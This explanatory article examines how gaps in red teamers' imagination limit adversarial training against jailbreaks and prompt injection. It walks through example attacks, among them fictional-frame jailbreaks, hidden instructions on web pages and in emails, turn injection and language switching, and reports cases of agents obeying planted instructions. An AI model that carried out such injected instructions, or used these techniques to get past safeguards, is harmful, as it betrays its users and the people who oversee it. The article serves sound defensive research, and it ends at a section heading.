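# How red teamers' imagination limits the coverage of adversarial training

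## What are red teaming and adversarial training, and how can a gap pass from one to the other?

Red teaming is the practice of deliberately attacking an AI system to find its failures before others do. In adversarial training, a developer uses these findings to train a model on attacks, rewarding or demonstrating the behaviour it wants so that the model learns to resist them. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes this pairing as common practice in industry. The pairing needs a supply of attacks, which a person or a program has to come up with.

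Before chatbots existed, researchers in the 2010s used adversarial training to harden image classifiers against altered pictures that fooled them. Human inventiveness mattered little in finding these attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) recount that simple algorithms that needed little computation broke the classifiers' defences far more effectively than any person could. Attacks on language models are harder to search for, because small changes of wording can have large and unpredictable effects, and up to 2025 skilled people working by trial and error routinely beat the algorithms. The attacks a language model trains against therefore depend a good deal on what its attackers think of.

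### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

A jailbreak is an input that a user writes to make a model do something its developer trained it to refuse. Suppose a developer trains a bookshop's assistant never to reveal the ending of a detective novel. A customer who tries to get the ending by asking for a scene in which a librarian reads the last page aloud is attempting a jailbreak.

In a prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in material that an AI agent reads. An agent is a model that acts for its user, for instance by sending email or running code. A recipe page might contain an instruction, in white type on a white background, to add bananas to the shopping list. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Fable 5.1 describes a more harmful example, an email with hidden instructions to forward a month of internal messages. The attacker can send that email to a thousand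 inboxes and get messages from every agent that obeys it.

The two attacks call for different training. Refusing is enough against a jailbreak. But the person who wanted the recipe made a legitimate request, and the agent needs the rest of the page to fulfill it, so it has to ignore the planted line and continue the task.

An attack technique is a way of constructing an attack, as distinct from the attack's wording or goal. The technique in the librarian scene is a fictional frame. Replacing the librarian with a night watchman changes the wording, and asking for a different secret changes the goal, but the technique stays the same. Related techniques form an attack family. Fictional frames and role-play, for example, might belong to the same family.

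### The cycle of attack and training

The cycle starts with candidate attacks. People can write them, but Google DeepMind (2025) found searching by hand slow and inefficient, and built an automated system to probe its Gemini models. In the set-up that He and colleagues describe for prompt injection, an attacker model writes a batch of injections for one task, a program plants each one in what the agent reads, and a check scores it 1 if the agent carried out the attacker's task and 0 if it did not. Reinforcement learning (training by reward) then makes the attacker model more likely to produce the injections that scored above the batch's average.

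Next, the developer keeps only the attacks that worked. The resulting collection can be large. He et al. ran an attacker called PISmith against a small open-weight model on 560 pairs of user and attacker tasks, and collected 7,132 successful injections. This is a count of texts, so it doesn't show how many techniques they used, which could be very few.

The developer then trains the agent. One method uses demonstrations. The developer records what the agent does when it reads the clean recipe page and trains it to do the same when it reads the page with the planted line. The other method uses reward. Let U be 1 if the agent completes the user's task and 0 otherwise, and let A be 1 if it completes the attacker's task and 0 otherwise. The reward is U × (1 − A), which equals 1 only when the agent completes the user's task and not the attacker's. Neither method gives the agent direct practice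 against a technique missing from the collection.

Finally, the developer tests the model again, often with attacks from the same source. OpenAI has documented this cycle unusually well for its model GPT-5.6. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker model of the same name against a changing population of defender models, and used its attacks to harden GPT-5.6. For one test, they ranked a set of GPT-Red's attacks by success rate, trained on the weaker half and kept the stronger half for evaluation. Developers keep such held-out attacks out of training to measure resistance to unfamiliar attacks, but these were only partly unfamiliar because the same attacker model produced both halves. Another test also used GPT-Red as the attacker, in scenarios from a public competition.

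Besides attacks from GPT-Red, OpenAI's tests included attacks that people had written for that competition, and the developers kept one whole area of work, agentic coding, out of this training. Still, stronger attacks from a familiar source mainly test whether the model can handle harder versions of what it practised. They cannot expose a technique that the source never produces. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that people may find classes of attack that GPT-Red did not produce.

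A gap passes from red teaming into the model when a technique is missing from the collection of attacks. The model then gets no practice against it, and a test drawn from the same collection won't show whether the technique works. If it does, the developer has a blind spot, meaning a kind of attack that succeeds against the model but is absent from the attacks used to test or train it.

### Reading a success rate

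Developers usually report the outcome of a test as an attack success rate, which can be measured per attempt or per scenario. The attempt-level rate is the share of all attempts that work. The scenario-level rate is the share of test scenarios (one agent, one task, one goal for the attacker) in which at least one attempt works. In one of Anthropic's coding tests, the attacker had 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. Against Claude Opus 5, it succeeded in only 2.68% of attempts, but it succeeded at least once in 27 of the 40 scenarios.

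The rate also depends on whether the attacker can respond to failure. A static attack set is a fixed list, written in advance and not adjusted to the model under test: a hundred ways of asking for the novel's ending, say, all of them last year's. An adaptive attacker revises attacks after seeing how the target responds. Refused the librarian scene, such an attacker might ask for a crossword in which the murderer's name is one across. (He and colleagues point out that machine-learning papers also call an attacker adaptive who merely knows how the defence works.)

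Adaptive attacks can succeed far more often than static ones. Nasr and colleagues tested two defences against prompt injection, one that marks off untrusted material with special delimiters and one that repeats the user's request after that material. Static attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while an adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. Most of the 12 defences they studied were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

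### Three kinds of gap

Adapting helps only within the range of attacks an attacker can try. Here, "imagination" means that range, for both people and attacker models. A model's range is the set of attacks it has a real chance of generating, which depends on its training. For example, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Shade, an attacker model from the security company Gray Swan, trained on material that included techniques from the company's public contests and practised against Claude models. Part of its repertoire therefore came from people, and its practice against Claude makes comparisons with other developers' models uncertain. Training can also narrow the range through mode collapse, in which a generator's output shrinks to a few patterns that earn high reward.

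One kind of gap is a technique that nobody tried. The coding test on Claude Opus 5 used an attacker called Shade, and Gray Swan later produced a stronger version, trained for longer and on a more diverse set of attacks. On the same 40 scenarios, success against Opus 5 rose from 2.68% of attempts to 90.93%, and from 27 scenarios to all 40. Training length and diversity changed together, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed, and an older Claude model answered some of the requests. Anthropic also regards the new attacker as a stress test, well beyond what it expects of real adversaries, because Gray Swan optimised it on the scenarios used for the test. Even so, the low initial success rate reflected the old attacker's limits at least as much as the model's robustness.

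Automated red teaming can also miss harms that nobody listed, because it needs a goal to reward and people generally write down the goals beforehand. GPT-Red received objectives such as extracting private data, running untrusted code or deleting files, and its jailbreak topics included self-harm and biological, chemical and cyber risks. An attacker model can find many ways to reach a listed goal and still never produce an example of an unlisted one. Gray Swan's injection benchmark, which Anthropic also uses, concentrates on irreversible actions and names data theft, data destruction, system compromise and unintended payments as examples. None of these covers a planted line that only biases an agent's comparison of two hotels.

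The remaining kind of gap is a setting nobody tested, such as a language, a tool, a long conversation or a way for text to reach the model. In February 2026, as VentureBeat reported, Claude Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 injection attempts in a constrained coding environment. In a graphical interface without added safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the figure reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. A developer who had tested only coding would have found no successful attacks. The weak setting also varies. In Anthropic's tests with the earlier version of Shade, Claude Opus 5 did worse in coding than in computer use, where 0.18% of attempts succeeded.

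Restrictions on the attacker also create such gaps. In a web-search task, GPT-Red could replace only one search result, so it did not train on attacks that split an instruction between two results. Wallace and colleagues also note that GPT-Red had less training on images, multi-turn conversations and jailbreaks.

A gap in settings can even grow during training. *AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) cites a case from the system card for Claude Opus 5.5. Training the model to recognise injections in tool results made early snapshots more likely to follow instructions planted in text that a user pastes in.

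These gaps can overlap. In their own experiments, Damianakis and Psounis broke a travel-booking scenario by writing the whole injection in French, and none of the three other automated attackers they ran succeeded by switching language. They class the switch as a technique, but a developer who had tested only in English might just as well call it a setting.

### Why an incomplete test flatters the model

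Damianakis and Psounis put the consequence for testing into an inequality. Let R_c be the model's resistance to attack family c, the share of scenarios in which it holds out against an attacker who uses only that family and uses it as well as possible. Let C be the set of all families and S the set of families that the test includes. Then

min { R_c : c in S } ≥ min { R_c : c in C }

The model's weakest resistance among the tested families is never lower than its weakest among all families, because the tested families are part of the full set. The two are equal when the test includes a family against which the model is weakest. Otherwise the test makes the model look stronger than it is, and omitting families can never make it look weaker.

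This holds for the weakest point but not for averages. An average over the tested families can be too high or too low, since the untested ones may be less effective. The weakest point matters because an attacker needs only one technique that works.

Real testers also fall short of the best possible attack within each family, which makes the model look even more robust than it is. Damianakis and Psounis cite a test in which Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios, with 150 attempts at each. It resisted in only 36% when the attacker was limited to turn injection, a technique that imitates the structure of a conversation. The general attacker was free to use turn injection too, but evidently did not exhaust it.

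Suppose ten attack techniques exist and the red team knows six. Its coverage, the share of techniques that its attacks include, is 60%. (The team can't calculate this figure because it doesn't know about the other four techniques, and estimating it is a separate problem.) After training, each of the six known techniques succeeds 5% of the time, and each of the other four succeeds 60% of the time. The team tests only the six it knows, so it measures a 5% success rate and misses the four techniques that still usually work.

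An attacker who picks one of the ten techniques at random succeeds (6 × 5% + 4 × 60%) / 10 = 27% of the time. An attacker who tries each technique once fails only if all ten attempts fail. If the attempts are independent, the chance of that is 0.95⁶ × 0.4⁴, or about 1.9%, so this attacker succeeds at least once about 98% of the time.

A team that measures 5% would naturally generate more examples of the six techniques and train again. The table compares the result with a model that resists all ten techniques equally well.

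| Success rates after training | Team measures | Random technique | Each technique once |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Six at 5%, four at 60% | 5% | 27% | 98.1% |
| Six at 1%, four at 60% | 1% | 24.6% | 97.6% |
| Six at 0%, four at 60% | 0% | 24% | 97.4% |
| All ten at 5% | 5% | 5% | 40.1% |

Cutting the team's own figure from 5% to 1% barely affects the persistent attacker, and even perfect resistance to all six would hardly help. The top and bottom rows are perhaps more troubling, because the team measures 5% in both and so cannot use its test to tell the two models apart.

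Independence is a generous assumption, because a model that resists one unfamiliar technique may well resist the next, which would lower the 98%. The figure could not fall below 60%, however, because any one of the four missing techniques succeeds that often by itself.

The example's conclusion depends on the 60% figure, which is an assumption. A model that has learned to ignore six kinds of planted instruction may have learned something about planted instructions in general, so the training may also help against the other four techniques.

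## Does a model trained on some kinds of attack resist kinds it has not seen?

Resistance transfers when training a model on familiar attacks also makes it resist unfamiliar ones. Researchers measure transfer by training a model on one set of attacks, testing it on others, and comparing the results with those of the same model before training. For the red team that knows six techniques out of ten, complete transfer would reduce the success rate of the other four from 60% to 5%, and the gap in the team's knowledge would do no harm. With no transfer, the rate would stay at 60%. It could also rise, if training against one kind of attack made the model easier to fool with another. Most experiments have found partial transfer, and a few have found a rise in the success rate.

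### Results from before 2025

The early evidence is mostly discouraging. *The Limitations of Adversarial Training and the Blind-Spot Attack* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) examined image classifiers that other researchers had trained on slightly altered pictures to make them resist attacks. The training worked well on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, where the best attack then available cut accuracy only from about 98% to 88%. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, a simple attack cut accuracy from 87% to less than 50%.

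Zhang and colleagues traced the difference to how well the training pictures covered the possible inputs. They used a neural network to convert each picture into a list of numbers, then measured the distance from each test picture to its nearest neighbours in the training data. On CIFAR-10, robustness declined as this distance grew. They also moved the digits away from the training data by changing each pixel value x to αx + β, with α close to 1 and β close to 0. This slightly alters a digit's contrast or greys its background. The classifiers read the adjusted digits almost as accurately as the originals, but small further alterations now fooled them easily.

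Zhang and colleagues call these thinly covered regions "blind-spots" and put about half of CIFAR-10's test pictures in them. The word has a different sense there, because the classifiers had practised against the attack itself, a small change to the pixels. Only the picture underneath was unfamiliar. (The adjustment also took the attack outside the limits within which the defence was meant to work, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge.)

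In 2022, Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety laboratory, used adversarial training on a text classifier meant to catch story continuations in which somebody gets injured. Contractors wrote passages that the classifier missed, and the researchers trained it on those. The time a contractor needed to find a new failure roughly doubled, from 13 to 26 minutes with a software aid and from 20 to 44 minutes without one. The training made the classifier harder to fool for the kind of attacker who had supplied the training data, though the contractors still succeeded in under an hour.

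*HarmBench*, a 2024 jailbreak benchmark, came with a chat model trained against jailbreaks found by an algorithm. Damianakis and Psounis cite it for the finding that adversarial training protects least against attacks unlike the one used in training.

Current models are far more capable than image classifiers and can explain what a prompt injection is, so they might plausibly learn something more general from the same kind of training.

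### Training on two templates

The most detailed recent experiments use small open-weight models, because researchers can retrain those cheaply. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen3-4B agent by demonstration, using a fixed collection of injections and attacks generated by an attacker model called RL-Hammer. RL-Hammer's attacks clustered on two templates, one that poses as an important message and one that exploits knowledge of the agent's tools. The researchers then tested the agent on five families of static attack, with 420 scenarios for each.

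The training raised the success rate of one family of attacks, InjecAgent, from 25.7% of scenarios (108) to 30.7% (129). Damianakis and Psounis attribute the rise to adding RL-Hammer's narrow attacks to adversarial training. But 25.7% is the rate for a model with no adversarial training, and He and colleagues list the same figure for the untrained model in *PIPETTE*, a later paper by the same four researchers. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of RL-Hammer's attacks from that of the fixed collection.

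Elsewhere the same training seemed to help. Across all five families, the average attack success rate fell from 33.3% of scenarios to 19.6%. But two of the five are templates on which RL-Hammer's attacks had clustered. The researchers had nominally held these two out of training, but the agent had practised against very similar attacks, so the overall drop can't simply be counted as transfer.

Before training, the other three families succeeded in 25.2%, 25.7% and 46.2% of scenarios, an average of 32.4%. After training, the average across all five families was 19.6%, so their rates added up to 98 percentage points. If the two familiar families had fallen to zero, the other three would have made up all 98 points, an average of 32.7%, which is no improvement. The familiar families probably didn't fall quite that far, so there was probably some transfer, but the average alone isn't enough to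 show it.

The result is more encouraging for Genetic Search, an adaptive attacker that builds new injections from earlier candidates and can use whatever works. On a separate set of 40 scenarios, its success rate fell from 57.5% to 40.0%, a difference of seven scenarios. But with no attack present, the trained agent completed only 49.5% of its ordinary tasks, down from 61.9%. An agent that gives up more often will also complete fewer of an attacker's tasks, so part of the apparent resistance may be a general loss of ability.

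He and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B on static attacks alone, this time using rewards. The six attacks in the study's training set were weak, each succeeding against the untrained model in between 6% and 17% of scenarios. Training on them lowered the average success rate of the five held-out families from 33.3% to 26.0%, and that of Genetic Search from 57.5% to 50.0%. It also badly hurt the model's performance on ordinary tasks, of which it completed only 44.3%.

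### A larger collection and a weaker agent

*PIPETTE* compares two whole collections of attacks, produced by running PISmith and RL-Hammer for 250 steps each on the same 560 training scenarios. PISmith broke 68.75% of the scenarios at least once and supplied the 7,132 injections already mentioned. RL-Hammer made twice as many attempts per step but broke 33.39% and supplied 4,282 injections. On these figures, a developer would pick PISmith.

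The researchers trained one copy of Qwen3-4B on each collection. They repeated the comparison with Llama-3.1-8B, for which the two attackers produced new, much smaller collections of 1,783 and 1,671 injections. They trained each model both by reward and by demonstration, which made four set-ups.

The trained agents then faced three attacks not used in training, on unfamiliar tasks. ChatInject is a static attack that imitates the markers separating the turns of a conversation. TAP and Genetic Search are adaptive attacks with about 250 attempts per scenario. The table gives the success rate of whichever attack did best, as a share of 40 scenarios.

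| Agent and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks | Extra scenarios lost with PISmith |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B, reward | 27.5% | 47.5% | 8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reward | 25.0% | 27.5% | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, demonstrations | 15.0% | 20.0% | 2 |
| Qwen3-4B, demonstrations | 15.0% | 12.5% | −1 |

PISmith's larger collection produced the more vulnerable agent in three set-ups out of four. Three of the four gaps, however, amount to one or two scenarios, including the one that went the other way. The case for a real difference rests on Qwen3-4B trained by reward, where attackers hijacked one agent in 19 scenarios and the other in 11. If the two agents were equally robust, luck would produce a gap of eight or more in roughly 8% of such comparisons. (The true figure is probably lower, because both agents faced the same 40 scenarios.)

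The 40 scenarios are also unusually hard, because He and colleagues picked ones where static attacks had already succeeded against the untrained Qwen3-4B. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, sensibly reads the results as a stress test on known weak spots. The rates are a poor guide to how often attacks would work on ordinary tasks, although the comparison between the two agents is still fair.

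PISmith broke twice as many scenarios as RL-Hammer and supplied two thirds more attacks for Qwen3-4B, but the agent trained on them showed no clear benefit. The experiment does not show that collecting more attacks makes a model worse.

It isn't obvious that training by reward helped the Llama model at all. Against the untrained model, TAP succeeded in 7.5% of the same 40 scenarios and Genetic Search in 17.5%, while ChatInject succeeded in 30.5% of a wider set of 420. The trained agents' worst rates, 25.0% and 27.5%, fall between the lowest and highest of these figures.

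### Is variety the reason?

He and colleagues suspect that PISmith reused a few techniques on more and more scenarios, so that its extra successes taught the agent nothing new. As evidence, they scored how well the techniques in each collection accounted for the unseen ChatInject attacks. RL-Hammer's score levelled off early, and PISmith's stayed flat or fell. By this measure both collections are narrow, which helps explain why neither produced a very robust agent but explains less of the gap between the two agents. The scores came from a language model whose judgements the researchers had not checked against people's.

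The two collections differ in other ways as well. PISmith's covers about 385 scenarios, with some 19 injections for each. RL-Hammer's covers about 187, with some 23 for each. The resulting agents differ in competence too. After training by reward on PISmith's attacks, Qwen3-4B still completed 60.8% of its ordinary tasks, almost as many as the untrained model. The version trained on RL-Hammer's attacks completed 54.6%, so a little of its resistance may have come from doing less. (That can't be the whole story, because with Llama the agent trained on PISmith's attacks was both less competent and slightly easier to hijack.)

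Changing the training method made more difference than changing the collection of injections. With the same 7,132 injections from PISmith, the best attack succeeded in 47.5% of scenarios when Qwen3-4B had trained by reward and in 12.5% when it had trained by demonstration. That is a difference of 14 scenarios, while the largest difference between collections was eight. But training by demonstration also reduced the completion of ordinary tasks. Qwen3-4B's rate fell to 53.6%, and Llama's fell from 40.2% to about 16% with either collection. An agent that completes so few tasks is hard to hijack even if it hasn't learned to resist injections.

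He and colleagues then built a third collection, using an attacker that earned extra reward for techniques it had not yet found. Agents trained on it did best in all four set-ups. For Qwen3-4B, the highest success rate among the three unseen attacks was 20.0% after training by reward and 2.5% after training on demonstrations. For Llama, the figures were 10.0% and 5.0%.

This fits the idea that variety helps, but other differences may also have contributed. The third collection was the largest for both models, with 8,299 injections for Qwen3-4B, and it covered the most scenarios. The new attacker also sampled 12 scenarios at each step, while the other two sampled four. He and colleagues acknowledge the differences in size and sampling, and say they have not shown that low coverage is the only cause.

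Their later ablation, a test that removes parts of a method to see what each contributes, doesn't isolate the effect of variety either, because it keeps the third collection fixed and varies how the agent trains on it. Training by reward alone cut the success rate of ChatInject, an unseen static attack, from 46.2% of 420 scenarios to 3.6%, and two additions to the training cut it to 1.4%. This transfer is impressive, but to measure the effect of variety, the researchers would have had to remove the attacker's reward for new techniques and change nothing else.

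He and colleagues had come closer to this in the earlier study. They ran RL-Hammer with and without a reward for variety, divided each run into five phases of 50 steps, and trained a fresh agent on the attacks from each phase. Without the reward, ChatInject's success rate against these agents rose from 20% in the first phase to 25% in the last. With the reward, it fell from 50% to 20%.

The trend favours variety, but the final difference is only five points. The run with the reward for variety started 30 points behind, a gap as large as its total improvement. Either the reward made the first batch of attacks much less useful for training, or results vary widely from one run to the next.

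The cleanest design would vary the number of techniques while keeping the number of attacks constant. A jailbreak study by Dabas and colleagues, cited by Damianakis and Psounis, did keep the training set the same size, and found that resistance to unseen attacks improved as the set covered more of the skills that attacks draw on. This gives decent reason to think that variety helps against jailbreaks. The injection experiments suggest that it helps against injections too, but they don't prove it.

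### How unfamiliar were GPT-5.6's held-out attacks?

OpenAI's results for GPT-5.6, a far larger model, are more encouraging. Wallace and colleagues tested it on the stronger half of GPT-Red's attacks, on agentic coding, and on one withheld dataset from each of the other areas of work, such as web search. Its average defense success rate rose above 50% on all of this held-out material and reached 89% at best. Ambiguous cases and grading errors make a perfect score impossible on some of the tests, so not all of the remaining failures are successful attacks.

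The researchers held out the stronger half of GPT-Red's attacks, which came from the same source as the half used for training, so this test mainly measures resistance to harder versions of familiar techniques. Withholding some techniques entirely from training would have better tested transfer to new kinds of attack.

The withheld datasets and the coding tasks differ more from the training data, because they change the work, the tools and the place where an attacker can write. Good results on them are evidence that resistance transfers from one setting to another. They are weaker evidence that it transfers to new techniques, since an instruction planted in a code repository can use the same trick as one planted in a search result.

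To test GPT-5.6 on attacks by a different author, Wallace and colleagues replayed attacks that people had written for the 2025 competition. GPT-5.6 resisted all of them, and the one recorded success was a grading mistake. This is the best of the results, but the attacks were also the least demanding, because the contestants had written them against older models and could not revise them after seeing how GPT-5.6 responded.

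GPT-Red was allowed to test and revise its attacks on GPT-5.6 in the competition's scenarios, and it succeeded in fewer than 4% of attempts. But GPT-5.6 had already trained against GPT-Red's attacks. None of these tests of planted instructions used an attacker that was both unfamiliar to the model and free to adapt, which is the kind a developer faces after release.

GPT-5.6 is best at resisting the kinds of attack it was trained on. One attack that GPT-Red discovered uses text that resembles the target model's own reasoning, so that the target mistakes the text for its own. GPT-5.1, which was not trained on GPT-Red's attacks, resisted this attack 5.2% of the time when it came through the chat, while GPT-5.6 resisted it 95.9% of the time. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, one version of GPT-5.6 failed on only about 0.05% of GPT-Red's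 direct attacks. Instructions hidden in emails, web pages and other material that agents read succeeded 2.9% to 3.8% of the time on average, depending on the version.

Wallace and colleagues do not report results for a version of GPT-5.6 trained without GPT-Red's attacks, so some of GPT-5.6's advantage over older models may come from being a better model in general. They also ran a smaller controlled experiment, in which one defender trained against an attacker that kept learning and others trained against attackers that did not. The defender that faced the learning attacker improved fastest on held-out tests and ended up the most robust. Training against a stronger attacker evidently transferred better, at least to the held-out tests that OpenAI chose.

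### When resistance transfers and when it fails

Resistance transfers most reliably when the attacker's technique is familiar from training and only the setting is new. He and colleagues trained their full defence, RETA, on shopping, software and daily-life tasks, then tested it without further training on two other benchmarks with different tasks and tools. The average success rate of static attacks fell from 58.6% to 9.1% on the first and from 55.4% to 0.1% on the second. The first benchmark's five attacks include escape characters, a false claim that the task is complete, and a combination of tricks, and RETA's training set contained attacks of all three kinds.

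Resistance to unseen attacks also depends on what the agent learns to do. He and colleagues kept the training set with the two overused templates but required the agent to reason, before each action, about whether the action followed from the user's request. Average attack success across the five held-out families dropped from 19.6% to 4.2%, and Genetic Search's success rate dropped from 40.0% to 27.5%. Completion of ordinary tasks recovered by about five points, so the agent wasn't just giving up more often. The user's request stays the same however an attacker words an injection, so it is a more consistent guide than the appearance of the injected text.

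(One detail calls for caution. The same averages for attack success and for tasks completed under attack, 4.19% and 51.2%, also appear in the paper's results for a differently described agent, so one of the two rows may contain a copying error.)

Reasoning also doesn't guarantee that a model will resist an attack. In some of the failures that He and colleagues inspected, the agent stated that an instruction was untrusted and then carried it out.

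Transfer fails when a model can do well in training by relying on a cue that is absent from the new attack. A likely example is the early snapshots of Claude Opus 5.5, which got worse at resisting instructions in pasted text after training on tool results. Anthropic describes similar training for browser agents, in which it plants injections in simulated web content and rewards Claude for identifying them and refusing to comply. Trained this way, a model could learn to treat tool results in particular as suspect, and perhaps the user's own message as safe by comparison. That explanation is a guess, and Damianakis and Psounis give no figure for the size of the effect.

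Success against a fixed list of unfamiliar attacks can also disappear once an attacker adapts. Damianakis and Psounis write that SecAlign, a training-based defence, was trained on two simple types of injection and was reported to resist stronger types that the model had never seen. Nasr and colleagues later attacked its successor, Meta-SecAlign, with adaptive methods and succeeded at least 95% of the time. The original test measured some real transfer, but only to the attacks on its list.

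Partial transfer therefore gives less protection than the average success rate suggests. Suppose training on the six known techniques also cuts the success rate of each of the four missing ones from 60% to 20%. An attacker who tries all ten once still succeeds at least once about 70% of the time, if the attempts are independent. Now suppose the transfer is uneven, so that three of the missing techniques fall to 5% and one stays at 60%. The average for the four drops slightly, to just under 19%, but the attacker's chance of success rises to about 75%.

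## What do human red teamers overlook, and why?

When training against some attacks only partly protects a model against others, a technique that red teamers leave out can stay dangerous. Developers determine much of what gets left out before anyone writes an attack, when they decide whom to hire, what to ask for and how to pay. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists a red team's make-up and instructions among the factors that can significantly change the outcome, including the range of risks tested.

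### A crowd in 2022

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) documents a red-teaming exercise from before ChatGPT in unusual detail. Anthropic hired 324 workers in the United States, 307 of them mainly through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. The workers held short conversations with chat models and produced 38,961 attacks. Anthropic told them to "make the AI behave badly", gave them a few example topics and let them decide what counted as harmful.

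Reviewers labelled a sample of 1,000 attacks by topic. The most common labels were discrimination, hate speech, violence, non-violent wrongdoing such as lying, and bullying. Child abuse, self-harm and terrorism came up less often. Nobody attacked the models' ability to write code, although their training data included Python programs. About 50 of the workers wrote roughly 80% of the attacks.

While testing informally, Anthropic's own staff asked a model to play a malevolent character, and it did. No attack in the whole collection uses this technique. Anthropic had trained the model partly on the crowd's judgements about which answers were more harmful, and the crowd had then attacked the trained versions 7,871 times without trying role-play. This is an early example of a gap in people's attacks that persisted through both training and testing.

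### Who the testers are

Of the 324 workers, 115 answered a demographic survey. Ninety-four were white, three were Asian and one was Hispanic. None was under 25, and 74 had at least a college degree. Because Anthropic collected the data anonymously, Ganguli and colleagues couldn't check whether different kinds of people wrote different attacks.

Red teamers' languages and training also limit what they find. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) cites research finding that most testing takes place only in English, and that most in-house red teamers know little about linguistics, culture, history, law or ethics. A tester who knows no Korean can't write an attack in Korean, and one who knows no law may not notice that a model's legal advice is dangerous.

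A tester with unusual knowledge might recognise a harm that others overlook, or know an attack technique that others wouldn't try. There is better evidence that such knowledge helps testers recognise harms than that it gives them new techniques.

The most direct comparison is *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024), in which 225 people held 8,360 conversations with a chat model. Some had to draw out hate speech or stereotypes about a particular group, defined by race, gender or both. Members of the group made half of these attacks (demographic matching), and outsiders made the other half as a control.

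Members got the model to break the rule they were attacking in 26% of conversations, and outsiders in 29%, a gap that chance could easily explain. They differed more in how they judged the results, with members rating 50% of the hate-speech conversations as violations and outsiders about 41%. For stereotypes the figures were 44% and 41%, which chance could also explain. Disagreements often concerned indirect references to a group or flattering stereotypes, which members more often counted as violations.

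Belonging to a group thus changed what people recognised as harmful, but had no clear effect on how often they could produce it. The two groups may still have used different methods, since different methods can succeed equally often, but Weidinger and colleagues did not compare the groups' methods.

For *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) recruited 20 people who had faced prejudice in South Korea for attending universities outside Seoul. People can easily mistake this prejudice for a fair judgement of merit, so an outsider may not recognise it as bias. The participants used their experiences of discrimination to decide how to probe the models, and they found biased answers. But the study had no comparison group of outsiders, so it can't show that outsiders would have missed these failures. Kim and colleagues also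 cite earlier work in which medical professionals found serious clinical risks that technical teams had overlooked.

Protecting testers can make a team less diverse. Kim and colleagues turned away seven applicants whose answers to a questionnaire showed signs of trauma. The precaution was sensible, but it may have excluded some of the people the prejudice had hurt most.

Many people expect red teamers with varied backgrounds to produce new techniques as well. *DAMAGeR*, a tutorial on red teaming (Nagireddy, Feffer and Baldini, 2025), states this as a belief and gives no measurements.

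### What the instructions ask for

Testers with an open brief can attack whatever they like, but they tend to think of the same things. Anthropic chose not to mention code in its instructions because it wanted to encourage creativity, and it received no attacks involving code.

Weidinger and colleagues tried the opposite approach. For each conversation, a program filled in a template with up to five parts, or parameters:

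- the rule that the model should break
- how hard to push (low, medium or high)
- the kind of user to imitate, such as someone looking up facts
- a topic, which the tester chose
- the group to target, if the rule concerned hate speech or stereotypes

These parametric instructions might tell one tester to pose as a curious reader and push hard for dangerous medical advice, and tell the next to push only lightly for a stereotype about Black women.

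To see what this changed, the researchers took up to 4,000 conversations each from STAR, Ganguli and colleagues' collection, and a public contest at the 2023 DEF CON hacker conference. They added conversations that ordinary users of a chat model had flagged because the model behaved badly. Software then grouped the conversations into 20 clusters by similarity of content. The table groups some of these clusters and gives their share of each collection.

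| Subject of the conversation | Ganguli and colleagues | DEF CON contest | STAR | Flagged by users |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Racism and gender or race bias | 6% | 3% | 42% | 4% |
| Crime and malicious requests | 36% | 8% | 4% | 2% |
| Passwords, personal and financial data | 3% | 25% | under 1% | 3% |
| Advice and recommendations | under 1% | under 1% | 1% | 30% |
| Software and image analysis | under 1% | under 1% | 0% | 13% |

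STAR's testers attacked the areas they were assigned, but their attacks were not more varied overall. STAR's three largest clusters held 56% of its conversations, compared with 52% for Ganguli and colleagues' collection and 43% for the contest. Weidinger and colleagues describe STAR as less clustered in one passage and as similar in another, and the counts fit the second description better. Within the area the researchers had chosen, the attacks were spread fairly evenly across racial and gender groups, except for non-binary people, Asian men and Hispanic men. The researchers couldn't recruit enough testers from those groups, and there were also fewer attacks on them.

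The last column is the most striking because advice, software and image analysis account for 44% of the conversations that users flagged, but less than 1% of those in the three red-teaming collections combined. Some of the flagged conversations may show a useless answer with no safety problem, and STAR's testers couldn't upload files. Even so, ordinary users ran into problems in areas that three sets of red teamers, with three different briefs, had rarely tested.

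The comparison sorts conversations by subject, so it can't show whether STAR's testers used more techniques than the others.

Instructions for red teamers still vary widely. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 exercises and methods, 38 of which relied on people, in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*. The instructions ranged from a single line to several hundred words. Some included complete worked attacks, while others had no examples and did not define harm.

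Feffer and colleagues then took the instructions from five exercises with human testers, rewrote them for different harms, and gave them to an AI attacker. Attempts succeeded more often when the instructions came from templates containing examples (21.7%) than when they didn't (14.4%). They succeeded less often when the templates defined the harm (15.1%) than when they didn't (18.7%). Changing the harm typically shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, nearly as much as changing the model under attack (about 1.31).

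This is weak evidence about people. The attacker was a model, and all the examples and definitions came from only five templates, so other differences between the templates could explain the gaps. The researchers also measured how often the attacks succeeded but not how varied they were. They suggest that an example gives the attacker a pattern to imitate. If so, examples could raise the success rate but make the attacks more alike, which would be a bad result for a developer who wants to find missing techniques.

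### What earns money, and how fast

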